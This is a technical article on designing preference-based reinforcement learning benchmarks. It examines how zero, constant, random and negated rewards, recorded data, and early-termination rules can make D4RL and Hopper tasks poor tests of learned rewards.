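# Designing preference-learning tests in which trivial or wrong rewards fail

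## How preference learning is tested, and what else can tell an agent its goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical feedback which actions to take. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards along a run. Most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 received 100 steps ahead adds about 0.37 to the return.

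For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. It is hard to define a clean table or a well-scrambled egg as a formula over a robot's sensor readings, and an agent trained on a rough formula often satisfies the formula but not the person. Preference learning replaces the formula with comparisons. A teacher, who may be a person or a program, looks at two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. Software fits a reward function to many such answers, and an agent trains on that function. Teachers can compare single actions or states, but *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) reports that most methods use trajectories, which are records of what an agent saw and did over time. Some methods learn a policy directly from the answers, so they have no inferred reward to test.

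### From comparisons to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this approach up to simulated robots and Atari games, and their design is still the standard one. They split the agent's behaviour into segments, which are short sequences of observations and actions, and showed contractors pairs of segments as video clips lasting one to two seconds. Contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. The researchers left out of the data any pair that a contractor declined to compare.

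The step from answers to numbers rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Writing $p = e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ take any value, positive or negative. For segments, the score is the sum of the learned reward $\hat r$ over the steps:

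$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means that the teacher prefers segment 1, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. Suppose the learned reward gives the three steps of segment 1 the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and those of segment 2 the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The sums are 2 and 1, so the predicted probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.73. Training adjusts $\hat r$, usually a neural network, to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the teacher's answer. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the teacher preferred segment 1 and 1.31 if the teacher preferred segment 2.

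The formula uses only the difference between the two sums. Adding 10 to every step in the example changes the sums to 32 and 31 but leaves the prediction at 0.73. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot determine the zero point of the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of zero. The choice of zero point can matter a great deal if episodes (single runs of the task) vary in length, but is harmless otherwise.

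A reward of zero everywhere predicts 0.5 for every pair, giving a loss of 0.69 per pair. Any other constant reward does the same if the segments are of equal length. An experimenter who checks the learned reward against fresh labels will therefore notice at once if it has learned nothing. This failure can go unnoticed when the experimenter looks at the policy's score instead.

The method has hardly changed in nine years. *PrefMoE* (2026) and *PrefO2O* (2026) both sum a learned reward over each segment, use the Bradley-Terry model to turn the sums into a preference probability, and minimise the cross-entropy against the preference labels.

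### From a reward to a policy, online or offline

Christiano and colleagues trained online, meaning the agent kept acting in its environment throughout. The policy produced new behaviour, the teacher compared segments of it, the reward model learned from the comparisons, and the policy trained against the updated reward, all concurrently. This provides labels for the situations the current policy gets into, but the reward keeps changing while the agent learns from it.

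In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed dataset of recorded steps, without interacting with the environment. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, applied preference learning to this setting. They draw segments from the recordings, ask the teacher for preferences between them, fit a reward to the answers, label every recorded step with the learned reward, and run an ordinary offline algorithm on the relabelled dataset. They do this for safety and cost, because a robot that learns from old recordings breaks nothing while it learns.

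Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use recorded behaviour. It trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the actions in the dataset, without using a reward. This makes it a useful reference point, because a cloned policy's performance comes from the data alone.

Offline reinforcement learning aims to do better than the recorded behaviour, so it has to evaluate actions that the recordings do not contain. An online agent that overrates an action can correct the error by trying it, but an offline agent cannot. Most modern offline algorithms therefore adopt some form of pessimism, a rule that assigns low value to actions that lead outside the data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common idea as optimising a lower bound on performance. Some algorithms do this by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour,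 others by subtracting a penalty from the value of rarely seen actions. In one simple version the penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the dataset contains that action in that state, so an action recorded once gets ten times the penalty of an action recorded a hundred times.

Much of the evidence on offline preference learning comes from one set of benchmarks, which Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released in *D4RL*. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator that scores the finished policy. The best-known tasks ask simulated bodies with names such as Hopper and HalfCheetah to run forward. Others involve mazes, a robotic hand, a kitchen and road traffic. Several datasets usually exist for the same body, and their names tell where the behaviour came from:

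- "random" data come from an untrained policy;
- "medium" data come from a policy whose training stopped partway;
- "medium-replay" data hold everything the agent recorded on its way to that level;
- "medium-expert" data mix expert behaviour with weaker behaviour in equal amounts.

Fu and colleagues built D4RL to compare offline algorithms that receive the true reward. Preference-learning researchers use it with that reward hidden, and its original design does not guarantee that the tasks suit this purpose. D4RL is still in use; *GoldenStart* (2026), for example, evaluates a new offline method on its mazes and robotic hand. The datasets reproduced on the Farama Foundation's *D4RL* page follow the same principles as the originals but do not all match them, which matters when comparing results across years.

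### Why experimenters hide a reward they already know

Preference learning is meant for tasks without a known reward function, but most experiments use tasks that have one, called the true reward, and hide it from the learner. For each pair of segments, a simulated teacher sums the true reward over each segment and prefers the one with the larger sum. The reward function fitted to these labels is called the learned reward. After training, the experimenter measures the agent's return under the true reward.

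There is a strong practical case for using simulated teachers with a hidden true reward, because human labels take time to collect. Christiano and colleagues needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time for each experiment with real people. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, ran every configuration ten times and tried six kinds of simulated teacher, some of them deliberately faulty. Human labellers could hardly have kept up. Nobody can read a person's reward function, so human labels also provide no exact standard for scoring the agent. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that, outside benchmarks, developers judge a reward model by the behaviour of a policy trained on it, and judge that behaviour by human approval, the same signal that trained the reward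 model. Errors in training and evaluation then tend to coincide. A hidden true reward at least removes this circularity.

Lee and colleagues report the outcome as a ratio, the average return of the agent that learned from preferences divided by the average return of an agent that trained on the true reward. Preference learning does well by this kind of comparison. Christiano and colleagues found that on eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, and agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better. They guess that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. That is plausible, and it already shows that the final score does not measure how closely the learned reward resembles the true one.

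### What a good score is evidence of

A high final score is evidence about the learned reward only if the agent could not have done well without it. If an agent reaches 95 on a scale where training on the true reward gives 100, and an agent trained on a reward of zero reaches 10 on the same task, the learned reward must be responsible for most of the first agent's score. If the zero-reward agent reaches 94, the 95 is almost no evidence of whether the learned reward is excellent or noise. The ratio that Lee and colleagues use cannot distinguish these cases because it contains only the upper reference point. Shin and colleagues normalise their results by putting the score of a randomly acting policy at the bottom of the scale. This is of limited help because a random policy has not been trained, whereas a zero-reward agent has been trained with the same data and algorithm as the agent it is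 compared with.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object more broadly to judging a reward by the policy it produces. This method gives false negatives, because a correct reward looks bad when the training algorithm fails to optimise it, and false positives, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment. They propose comparing the learned reward directly with the true one, using a distance they call EPIC, and prove that a small distance limits how much return the agent can lose. Benchmark builders can usually do this, since they know the true reward. However, Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between rewards can show that an agent *will* lose return. In their example, the environment jumps to a random state whatever the agent does, so every policy earns the same return under any reward. This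 is the extreme case of a task that cannot test reward learning, and detecting it requires examining the task itself, because comparing two reward functions would not reveal it.

Real benchmarks are less absurd than that, but Shin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found D4RL tasks on which agents trained on a reward of zero score about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Such an agent must be getting its goal from something other than the reward, and there are three possible sources.

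- **The recorded data.** If the people or programs that produced a dataset were already good at the task, a policy that stays close to their behaviour will be good at it too.
- **The rules that end an episode.** When a run stops as soon as the robot falls over, the stopping rule itself encodes information about the task, as Christiano and colleagues noticed in 2017, which is why they removed such rules from their experiments.
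- **The built-in tendencies of the training algorithm.** Pessimism draws an agent towards familiar situations whatever the reward, and Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, a suite of small diagnostic tasks, found implementations of imitation learning that prolong episodes or cut them short because of how they value the final state.

These hints are useful to a practitioner who wants a robot to walk, but they become a problem when someone credits the resulting score to the preferences.

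### Trivial and misspecified rewards

Wrong rewards come in two kinds that need different tests. The first kind, trivial rewards, carries no information about the task. The simplest example is zero at every step, but other constants and random numbers are also trivial. In their checks, Shin and colleagues used zero and the dataset's average reward, each assigned to every step.

A misspecified reward carries some information about the task but differs from the true reward in a way that can change which policy is best. A learned reward is not misspecified if it differs from the true one only by changes that leave the best policies the same in any environment. Gleave and colleagues list such changes, including multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which rewards the agent for moving to a state $s'$ that a function $\Phi$ rates above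 the current state $s$ and penalizes it for moving back.

Christiano and colleagues accidentally produced a clear example of a misspecified reward. In one variant of their experiments, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The negated true reward, which experimenters often use, also counts as misspecified under this definition, since it ranks all outcomes in exactly the reverse order.

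*CriticHack* (2026) documents a failure that is harder to notice than that of the Pong agents, in robots that learn from a visual reward model. The reward model separated successes from failures, and the task success rate rose during training, but the policy also acted on the wrong object more often, both in simulation and on a physical robot. Reaching for the wrong object looks like progress, so the reward model scored it above clumsier failures, and optimisation produced more of it along with more successes.

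A test that detects trivial rewards can still miss misspecified ones. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states, where the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. An agent trained on a reward of zero has no reason to go to A, so it fails unless something besides the reward steers it there. An agent trained on the misspecified reward goes to A and gets a perfect score. The mistake shows only when A is unavailable and the agent goes to C instead, the state the user likes least.

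## Measuring whether a task depends on its reward

One way to find out whether a task depends on its reward is to remove the reward and train again. Shin and colleagues did this on 17 D4RL datasets before using any of them to test their own preference-learning method. Their measure is easy to reuse, but it has weaknesses that can lead someone unaware of them to keep the wrong tasks.

### Zero and constant rewards on D4RL

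For each dataset, Shin and colleagues trained agents on the true reward, on a reward of zero, and on a constant reward equal to the dataset's average true reward. They scored every trained policy on the true reward and averaged the scores over three training runs that differed only in their random seeds. Their main table covers one algorithm, Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR), which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to better returns than expected. The table also has a column headed RANDOM, which they do not explain there.

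They turn each row into a degradation percentage:

$$D = \frac{\max\big(J_{\text{true}} - \max(J_{\text{const}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}),\, 0\big)}{J_{\text{true}} - \min(J_{\text{const}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}})} \times 100\%$$

Each $J$ is an average score under the true reward, and the subscript indicates what the agent trained on. The numerator is how far the true-reward agent scores above the best of the three baselines, or zero if a baseline scores higher. The denominator is how far it scores above the worst baseline.

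In Maze2D-Umaze, the agent steers a ball through a small maze to a fixed target. It scores 104.4 with the true reward, 56.5 with the constant and 55.0 with zero, and the RANDOM figure is 49.5. The percentage is (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5), or about 87% (the table has 87.3, presumably from unrounded scores), so most of the agent's improvement over RANDOM depends on the true reward. In Hopper-Medium, where a one-legged body has to hop forward, the agent scores 1152.1 with the true reward and 1192.8 with the constant. Since the true reward gives no improvement over the constant, the numerator and the percentage are both zero.

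| Dataset | Degradation (%) | True reward | Zero | Constant | RANDOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 87.3 | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 86.3 | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Flow-Merge-Random | 57.7 | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 |
| Kitchen-Complete | 25.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 20.0 | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 |
| Kitchen-Mixed | 16.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
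| HalfCheetah-Medium-Replay | 4.6 | 4138.2 | 3830.2 | 3934.7 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah-Medium | 2.5 | 4096.0 | 3898.3 | 3984.4 | −285.8 |
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | 1.2 | 623 | 587.3 | 615.8 | 18.3 |
| Hopper-Random | 0.0 | 123.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 18.3 |
| Hopper-Medium | 0.0 | 1152.1 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah-Expert | 0.0 | 467.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | −285.8 |
| Kitchen-Partial | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

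The four datasets left out of this table all came in below 12%. Shin and colleagues set the bar at 20%, to leave their method enough room to improve on uninformative rewards, and kept five tasks:

- Maze2D-Umaze and Maze2D-Medium, the two mazes;
- Flow-Merge-Random, in which the agent directs traffic where two roads join;
- HalfCheetah-Random, in which a two-legged body has to run;
- Kitchen-Complete, in which a robot arm handles a kettle, a microwave and other fittings.

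On six of the 17 datasets the constant beat the true reward outright.

Their later results show why this check is useful. They compared five ways of choosing which comparisons to show the teacher, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100. On HalfCheetah-Medium, the five methods scored between 94.4 and 103.0, while the constant reward would score about 97, so one method did worse than a reward that contains no preferences. On Maze2D-Umaze, they scored between 61.3 and 93.5, while the constant reward would score about 13. So only the maze results provide evidence about the learned rewards and distinguish the five methods.

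### Where the percentage is fragile

The RANDOM column lists −285.8 for all five HalfCheetah datasets and 18.3 for all five Hopper datasets, and the appendix repeats both numbers for three other algorithms. An agent trained on random rewards would score differently on different data, so the column almost certainly gives the score of an untrained policy that acts at random. This fits how Shin and colleagues normalise their other results, and it means they tested neither random rewards nor the negated true reward.

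The untrained policy has a large effect on the percentage. It outscores both trained baselines on Maze2D-Medium and Flow-Merge, but on most other datasets it scores lowest and so sets the bottom of the scale. On Hopper-Medium-Expert, the true reward yields 7.2 points more than the constant. The untrained policy scores 18.3, which makes the denominator about 605 and the degradation 1.2%. Without the untrained policy, the worst baseline would be the zero-reward agent at 587.3, the denominator would shrink to 35.7, and the degradation would be 20.2%, enough to keep the task. The ratio approaches 100% as the baseline scores get closer together, however little the true reward adds. Anyone who reuses the formula should include an untrained policy and report the scores next to the percentage.

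*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier version of the work, used the absolute score of the true-reward agent as the denominator and set the bar at 25%. That formula becomes unreliable when the score is close to zero. On HalfCheetah-Random the true-reward agent scores 11.0, so the 2021 formula gave a degradation of 539.1%. For the same results, the 2023 formula gives 59.3/296.8, which is 19.98% before rounding, although the stated rule is "over 20%". In the 2021 version, Kitchen-Complete was the borderline case, at exactly 25.0%. The five chosen tasks stayed the same although both the formula and the bar changed. Under the new formula with the old bar, HalfCheetah-Random would have been excluded.

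Kitchen-Complete and Kitchen-Partial have identical scores in every column, yet their degradation percentages are 25.0 and 0.0. Rounding can explain this, because a true-reward score of 0.33 and a zero-reward score of 0.25 both round to 0.3, and the gap between them is about a quarter of the larger score. If so, Kitchen-Complete was kept because of digits the table does not show. Rounding cannot explain the Kitchen-Mixed percentage. The constant-reward agent scores 0.5 there and the true-reward agent scores 0.3, so the degradation must be zero, but both versions give 16.7. Either a score or the percentage is wrong. The error did not affect the selection, since 16.7 fails both thresholds.

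In the remaining three of the five tasks (the two mazes and Flow-Merge), the gap does not depend on rounding or on where the threshold is set.

### A weak algorithm looks like an irrelevant reward

A percentage may be low because something other than the reward gives the agent its goal, or because the algorithm fails to turn the reward into good behaviour. The HalfCheetah-Expert row is a clear case of the second. AWR with the true reward scores 467.8 there, compared with 4096.0 on HalfCheetah-Medium, even though the expert data come from a much better policy.

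The data are good enough for an offline algorithm to score well. Bootstrapping Error Accumulation Reduction (BEAR), another offline algorithm that Shin and colleagues ran, scores 11,329.1 on the same task. Plain behaviour cloning also does well on expert HalfCheetah data. Li and colleagues report a score of 92.9 for it on D4RL's normalised scale, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Shin and colleagues prove that AWR with a zero reward should be equivalent to behaviour cloning, yet it scored only 493.1. These AWR runs therefore failed for some reason unrelated to the reward, and their 0% is not evidence that the reward is irrelevant.

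Shin and colleagues conclude that with expert data a trivial reward often leads to expert performance. They are probably right, but their main table is not good evidence for it. The support comes from BEAR, which scored 11,268.9 with a constant reward and 10,627.6 with zero reward.

The appendix repeats the check with BEAR, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL). Its percentages still use the 2021 denominator, so they are not comparable with those in the main table. The values below apply the 2023 formula to the printed scores, except in the Kitchen-Complete row, where the scores have too few digits. That row uses the percentages that Shin and colleagues published. The two formulas agree there because the untrained policy scores 0.

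| Dataset | AWR | BCQ | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 87 | 81 | 32 | 75 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 86 | 74 | 0 | 71 |
| Flow-Merge-Random | 58 | 94 | 0 | 37 |
| Kitchen-Complete | 25 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 20 | under 1 | under 1 | 96 |
| HalfCheetah-Medium-Replay | 5 | 6 | 14 | 73 |
| Hopper-Medium | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only Maze2D-Umaze passes the 20% bar with all four algorithms. The two zeros for BEAR on kept tasks are another sign of weak training, because BEAR with the true reward does worse there than the untrained policy (18.6 against 44.8 in the maze, 75.9 against 117.0 in traffic). On HalfCheetah-Random, AWR barely learns to move, so the reward has little chance to matter, but CQL scores 3140.7 with the true reward and −158.5 with zero reward. HalfCheetah-Medium-Replay, which the AWR results ruled out, also looks like a good test for CQL.

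The dataset and the algorithm therefore together determine whether a task depends on its reward. An experimenter who picks tasks from the AWR column and then trains with CQL has not checked whether those tasks depend on their rewards under CQL. The evidence against Hopper-Medium is stronger, since it stays under 10% with every algorithm.

### Judging by the worst wrong reward

Li and colleagues studied the same phenomenon by measuring how far a dataset protects an agent from a bad reward. A dataset has this property, which they call positive data bias, when policies that stay within the data tend to do well on the true reward, whichever reward the agent is following. They estimate it using three wrong rewards: zero, a random number between 0 and 1 for each recorded step, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

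$$\text{estimated positive bias} = \frac{\hat J^\star}{\max\{\hat J^\star - \min\{J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}, J_{\text{neg}}\},\, 0\}}$$

Here $\hat J^\star$ is the estimated best possible return. The denominator is how far the worst of the three agents falls short of $\hat J^\star$, so the estimate is one divided by the fraction of $\hat J^\star$ that this agent misses. The estimate is 1 if the agent's return is zero, 2 if its return is half of $\hat J^\star$, and 10 if its return is nine tenths of $\hat J^\star$. If the agent matches or exceeds $\hat J^\star$, the estimate is infinite.

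On Hopper-Medium, agents trained with ATAC (Adversarially Trained Actor Critic), one of the more strongly pessimistic algorithms Li and colleagues ran, score 94.0, 92.3 and 91.5 with zero, random and negated rewards. If the best return is 100, the expert's score on D4RL's scale, the estimated bias is 100/(100 − 91.5), or 11.8. The best return of 100 is an assumption, but it fits the two datasets they mark as infinitely biased, Hopper-Expert and Walker2d-Expert, where even the worst agent scores above 100.

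With CQL on the same data, the random-reward agent scores 36.9 and the estimate falls to 1.6, so the estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the data. A high estimate shows that the data itself can lead an agent to a good score. A low estimate is ambiguous, because the data may lack the bias or the algorithm may have failed to exploit it.

The scale is also awkward. Raising the worst agent's score from 90 to 95 doubles the estimate from 10 to 20, while raising it from 10 to 20 increases the estimate only from 1.11 to 1.25. An average over datasets would therefore mostly reflect the few with high estimates. The plain shortfall, 8.5 points in the Hopper-Medium example, is easier to interpret.

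For someone choosing tests, the most serious limitation of the formula is that it leaves out the score of the agent trained on the true reward. On HalfCheetah-Random, ATAC scores 2.2 with the true reward and with each of the three wrong rewards, so even an accurate learned reward is unlikely to change the score. The wrong-reward scores nevertheless give an estimate of 1.02, which makes the task look ideal for a test because the data give hardly any help.

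### Best baseline or worst baseline

The degradation percentage compares the true reward with the best uninformative baseline, while the bias estimate uses the worst of the wrong rewards. This difference matters for CQL on HalfCheetah-Medium-Expert, where Li and colleagues report scores of 75.2 with the true reward, 81.2 with zero, 69.6 with random numbers and 42.4 with the negated reward. The zero-reward agent outscored the true-reward agent, so an agent does not need a good reward on this task, although a bad enough one can lower its score. An experimenter who tried only the negated reward would see the score fall by almost half and wrongly conclude that the task depends heavily on its reward.

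The best uninformative baseline is the right choice for someone who wants to credit a score to the preferences. If even one trivial reward does just as well, that claim fails, however many other baselines score worse. The worst wrong reward suits a practitioner who already has a dataset, does not trust its reward, and wants to know how badly an agent could perform. One bad failure matters for that purpose even if the other agents score well.

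A benchmark can still use the negated reward to check whether the agent responds to its reward at all. If the zero-reward agent does well and the negated-reward agent does badly, the reward can change the agent's behaviour, but the task does not require a reward. If both do well, either the agent is ignoring the reward or the data leave it almost no way to do badly. If even the agent trained on the true reward does badly, either the algorithm is at fault or the data do not contain the behaviour the task needs.

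It should not, however, enter the maximum in the degradation formula, because it is a misspecified reward and not an uninformative one.

### What a sound check reports

A check that covers these cases needs the following runs, all with the same algorithm and data as the preference-trained agent unless noted:

| What the agent trains on | What its score contributes |
|---|---|
| True reward | The upper reference point, and evidence that the algorithm can learn the task |
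| Zero | The score available without any reward |
| A constant, positive and negative | The effect of simply making episodes longer or shorter |
| Random numbers | The score when the reward varies but means nothing |
| Negated true reward | Whether the reward can steer the agent away from the goal |
| No reward: behaviour cloning | The score from copying the data |
| No training: a random policy | The bottom of the scale |

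A zero reward and a nonzero constant reward can give very different results. On Hopper-Random, AWR scores 29.1 with zero, 129.8 with a constant equal to the dataset's average reward, and 123.3 with the true reward. If Shin and colleagues had tested only zero, they would have measured a degradation of about 90%, the highest in their table, and kept a task on which a constant does better than the true reward. A positive constant does well because it gives long episodes a higher return than short ones, and long episodes in Hopper are usually the good ones. Their constant also took its sign from the true reward, which leaks a little information. Testing both a positive and a negative constant avoids this.

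Behaviour cloning cannot replace the zero-reward run either, although many papers report it as their only reward-free baseline. On Hopper-Medium, Li and colleagues' cloned policy scores 53.3, ATAC with a reward of zero scores 94.0, and ATAC with the true reward scores 84.8. The true-reward run's gain of more than 30 points over cloning therefore came from the algorithm, but a comparison with cloning alone would make it look like an effect of the reward. Cloning is useful next to the zero-reward run, because the difference between the two shows how much the algorithm adds on its own. For AWR the two runs should score the same, and a large difference would point to a bug.

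At least two algorithms should be run on the whole set, including the one that the preference experiments will use. They should be tuned equally carefully in every row. For most of their algorithms, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of pessimism on each combination of dataset and reward, chose the setting with the best true score, and then reran it with new seeds. This tuning gives the zero-reward baseline a little information about the true reward, which makes the baseline harder to beat. A benchmark designer can accept that, because a task that still shows a gap has passed a stricter test. Tuning only the true-reward agent would make tasks look more dependent on their rewards than they are.

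The runs being compared should differ only in their reward. In Hopper and in Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, Li and colleagues also removed the recorded steps on which the body falls whenever they trained on a wrong reward. On Walker2d-Medium, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward, but it also scored 2.1 with the true reward when the falls were removed. The missing steps can therefore account for the entire drop, so the drop doesn't show that the reward matters. Removing the falls barely changed ATAC's score, which went from 86.8 to 86.4.

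The same training code can give different results with a different network. With CQL on HalfCheetah-Medium-Expert, the zero reward outscored the true reward, but this lead disappeared when Li and colleagues gave CQL the network design they used for ATAC. The true reward then scored 88.0 and the best wrong reward 80.0. The zero reward's lead is therefore not robust, but the task is still a poor test because the gap is only about 9% of the true reward's score.

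Every score also needs an uncertainty interval, and so does the degradation percentage calculated from those scores. The formula uses the highest of several noisy baseline scores, which tends to be one that was high by chance, and this lowers the percentage. It also sets every negative gap to zero, which hides the gap's size. Li and colleagues ran ten seeds and reported standard errors. On Hopper-Medium, ATAC scored 84.8 ± 1.5 with the true reward and 94.0 ± 0.6 with zero reward. The difference is more than five standard errors, so the true reward really did worse in that experiment. Shin and colleagues' 40-point difference on the same task comes from three seeds and has no interval, so it could easily be noise.

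Three seeds are too few for borderline cases. On Kitchen-Complete, one of Shin and colleagues' preference methods averages 158.8, but its interquartile mean for the same runs, which gives less weight to the lowest and highest, is 102.8. Li and colleagues trained PSPI, another pessimistic algorithm, on random rewards with the Hopper-Medium-Expert data. It averaged 101.1, which is expert level, over the two seeds they used for tuning, but only 58.8 over ten new ones. Part of that drop is due to selection, because they had picked the setting for doing well on the first two seeds.

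## Alive bonuses and early episode endings

An agent that trains online has no recorded data to stay close to, but on tasks such as Hopper it can still do fairly well with an uninformative reward because of early termination, the rule that ends an episode as soon as the agent fails. A programmer wrote the definition of failure into the simulator, and it helps every agent, whatever reward the agent trains on.

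### What Hopper rewards and when it stops

A policy moves Hopper's one-legged body by applying torque at three joints. The task comes from Gym, OpenAI's collection of standard environments, which continues under the name Gymnasium. According to Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the documentation page for the task, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = \text{alive bonus} + \frac{x_{t+1} - x_t}{0.008} - 0.001\,\lVert a_t \rVert^2$$

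The alive bonus is 1 for every step on which the body has not fallen. The second term is forward speed, calculated from the torso's horizontal position $x$ in metres and the step length of 0.008 seconds. The third is a control cost on the torques $a_t$. Each torque lies between −1 and 1, so the cost never exceeds 0.003 per step and hardly matters. A hopper moving at 2 metres per second earns about 3 points per step, one of them for staying up.

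The hopper's episode ends when its torso, which starts at a height of 1.25 metres, drops to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction. It also ends if any other reading goes beyond ±100. Otherwise, the episode lasts 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds.

A body that stands still for the full eight seconds collects about 1,000 points. Gymnasium lists 3,800 as the task's reward threshold, so standing still earns roughly a quarter of a good score.

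### Constant rewards of +1, 0 and −1

Take one agent that falls at step 20 and another that lasts all 1,000 steps, and give both the same reward at every step. Their returns, without discounting, are:

| Reward per step | Falls at step 20 | Lasts 1,000 steps | Any agent, if every episode lasts 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −20 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

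A constant reward of +1 per step favours the agent that stays upright, −1 favours the agent that falls as fast as it can, and 0 favours neither. Discounting narrows the gap between their returns but does not close it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of +1 per step gives a return of 18.2 to the agent that falls and 100.0 to the agent that stays upright.

The last column applies if the simulator keeps running after a fall. Every policy then earns the same return under any constant reward, so a constant reward can no longer influence which behavior the agent learns.

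The constants differ because the agent gets no reward after an episode ends. Ending is equivalent to moving into a state that gives zero reward forever, and a reward of +1 or −1 is good or bad only by comparison with that zero. The documentation for imitation, a software library for reward learning and imitation learning, gives two other examples. In CartPole, the episode ends when a pole falls off balance, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. According to the documentation, an agent can solve either task if it learns "a single bit: the sign of the reward".

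The same rule affects recorded data, because longer Hopper episodes are usually better ones, a pattern known as length bias.

### Preferences leave the zero point open

Preference learning is poorly placed to find that single bit. Let two segments have the same length $k$, let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of the learned reward over them, and add a constant $c$ to the reward at every step. The Bradley-Terry probability that the teacher prefers the first segment becomes

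$$\frac{e^{R_1 + kc}}{e^{R_1 + kc} + e^{R_2 + kc}} = \frac{e^{kc}\,e^{R_1}}{e^{kc}\,(e^{R_1} + e^{R_2})} = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The constant cancels, so every value of $c$ fits the labels equally well. It does not cancel in the policy's expected return. If $J_0(\pi)$ is the undiscounted return of policy $\pi$ before the change and $T$ is the length of an episode, the return afterwards is

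$$J_c(\pi) = J_0(\pi) + c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[T]$$

When every episode has the same length, the second term is the same for all policies, so the best policy does not change. If a policy can influence the length, a positive $c$ rewards it for staying in the episode and a negative $c$ penalizes it for staying.

Suppose the learned reward gives a steady hopper 2 points per step for 1,000 steps and a clumsy one 1 point per step until it falls at step 20. Their returns are 2,000 and 20. Subtracting 3 from the reward at every step changes the returns to −1,000 and −40, so falling becomes the better choice. The order flips once the subtracted amount exceeds about 2.02. Testing the learned reward against fresh labels would not detect the change, because the predicted preferences stay the same.

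Comparisons between segments of unequal length would constrain $c$, because a factor of $e^{c(k_1 - k_2)}$ does not cancel. This works with a simulated teacher that adds up the true reward over each segment, but it is much less clear that a person comparing a one-second clip with a two-second clip adds anything up.

Freire and colleagues built two tasks that isolate the problem. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or go to a third state, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ the true reward is +1 everywhere, so the agent should stay. In EarlyTerm− it is −1 everywhere, so the agent should leave. They ran an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method on both tasks with 15 random seeds. Because all segments of equal length have the same true reward, the comparisons gave the reward model no information, and it kept its randomly initialised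 values. Some runs reached expert performance because those values happened to have the right sign, and others did no better than random. Both tasks are part of seals, the software suite that grew out of this work, and its *Diagnostic Tasks* lists them as EarlyTermPos and EarlyTermNeg. They take minutes to run and are a good first test of any preference-learning code that has to handle episodes of varying length.

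### Normalisation fills the gap

The labels do not determine the zero point, so another part of the software sets it, often a normalisation step such as the shift to a mean of zero that Christiano and colleagues used.

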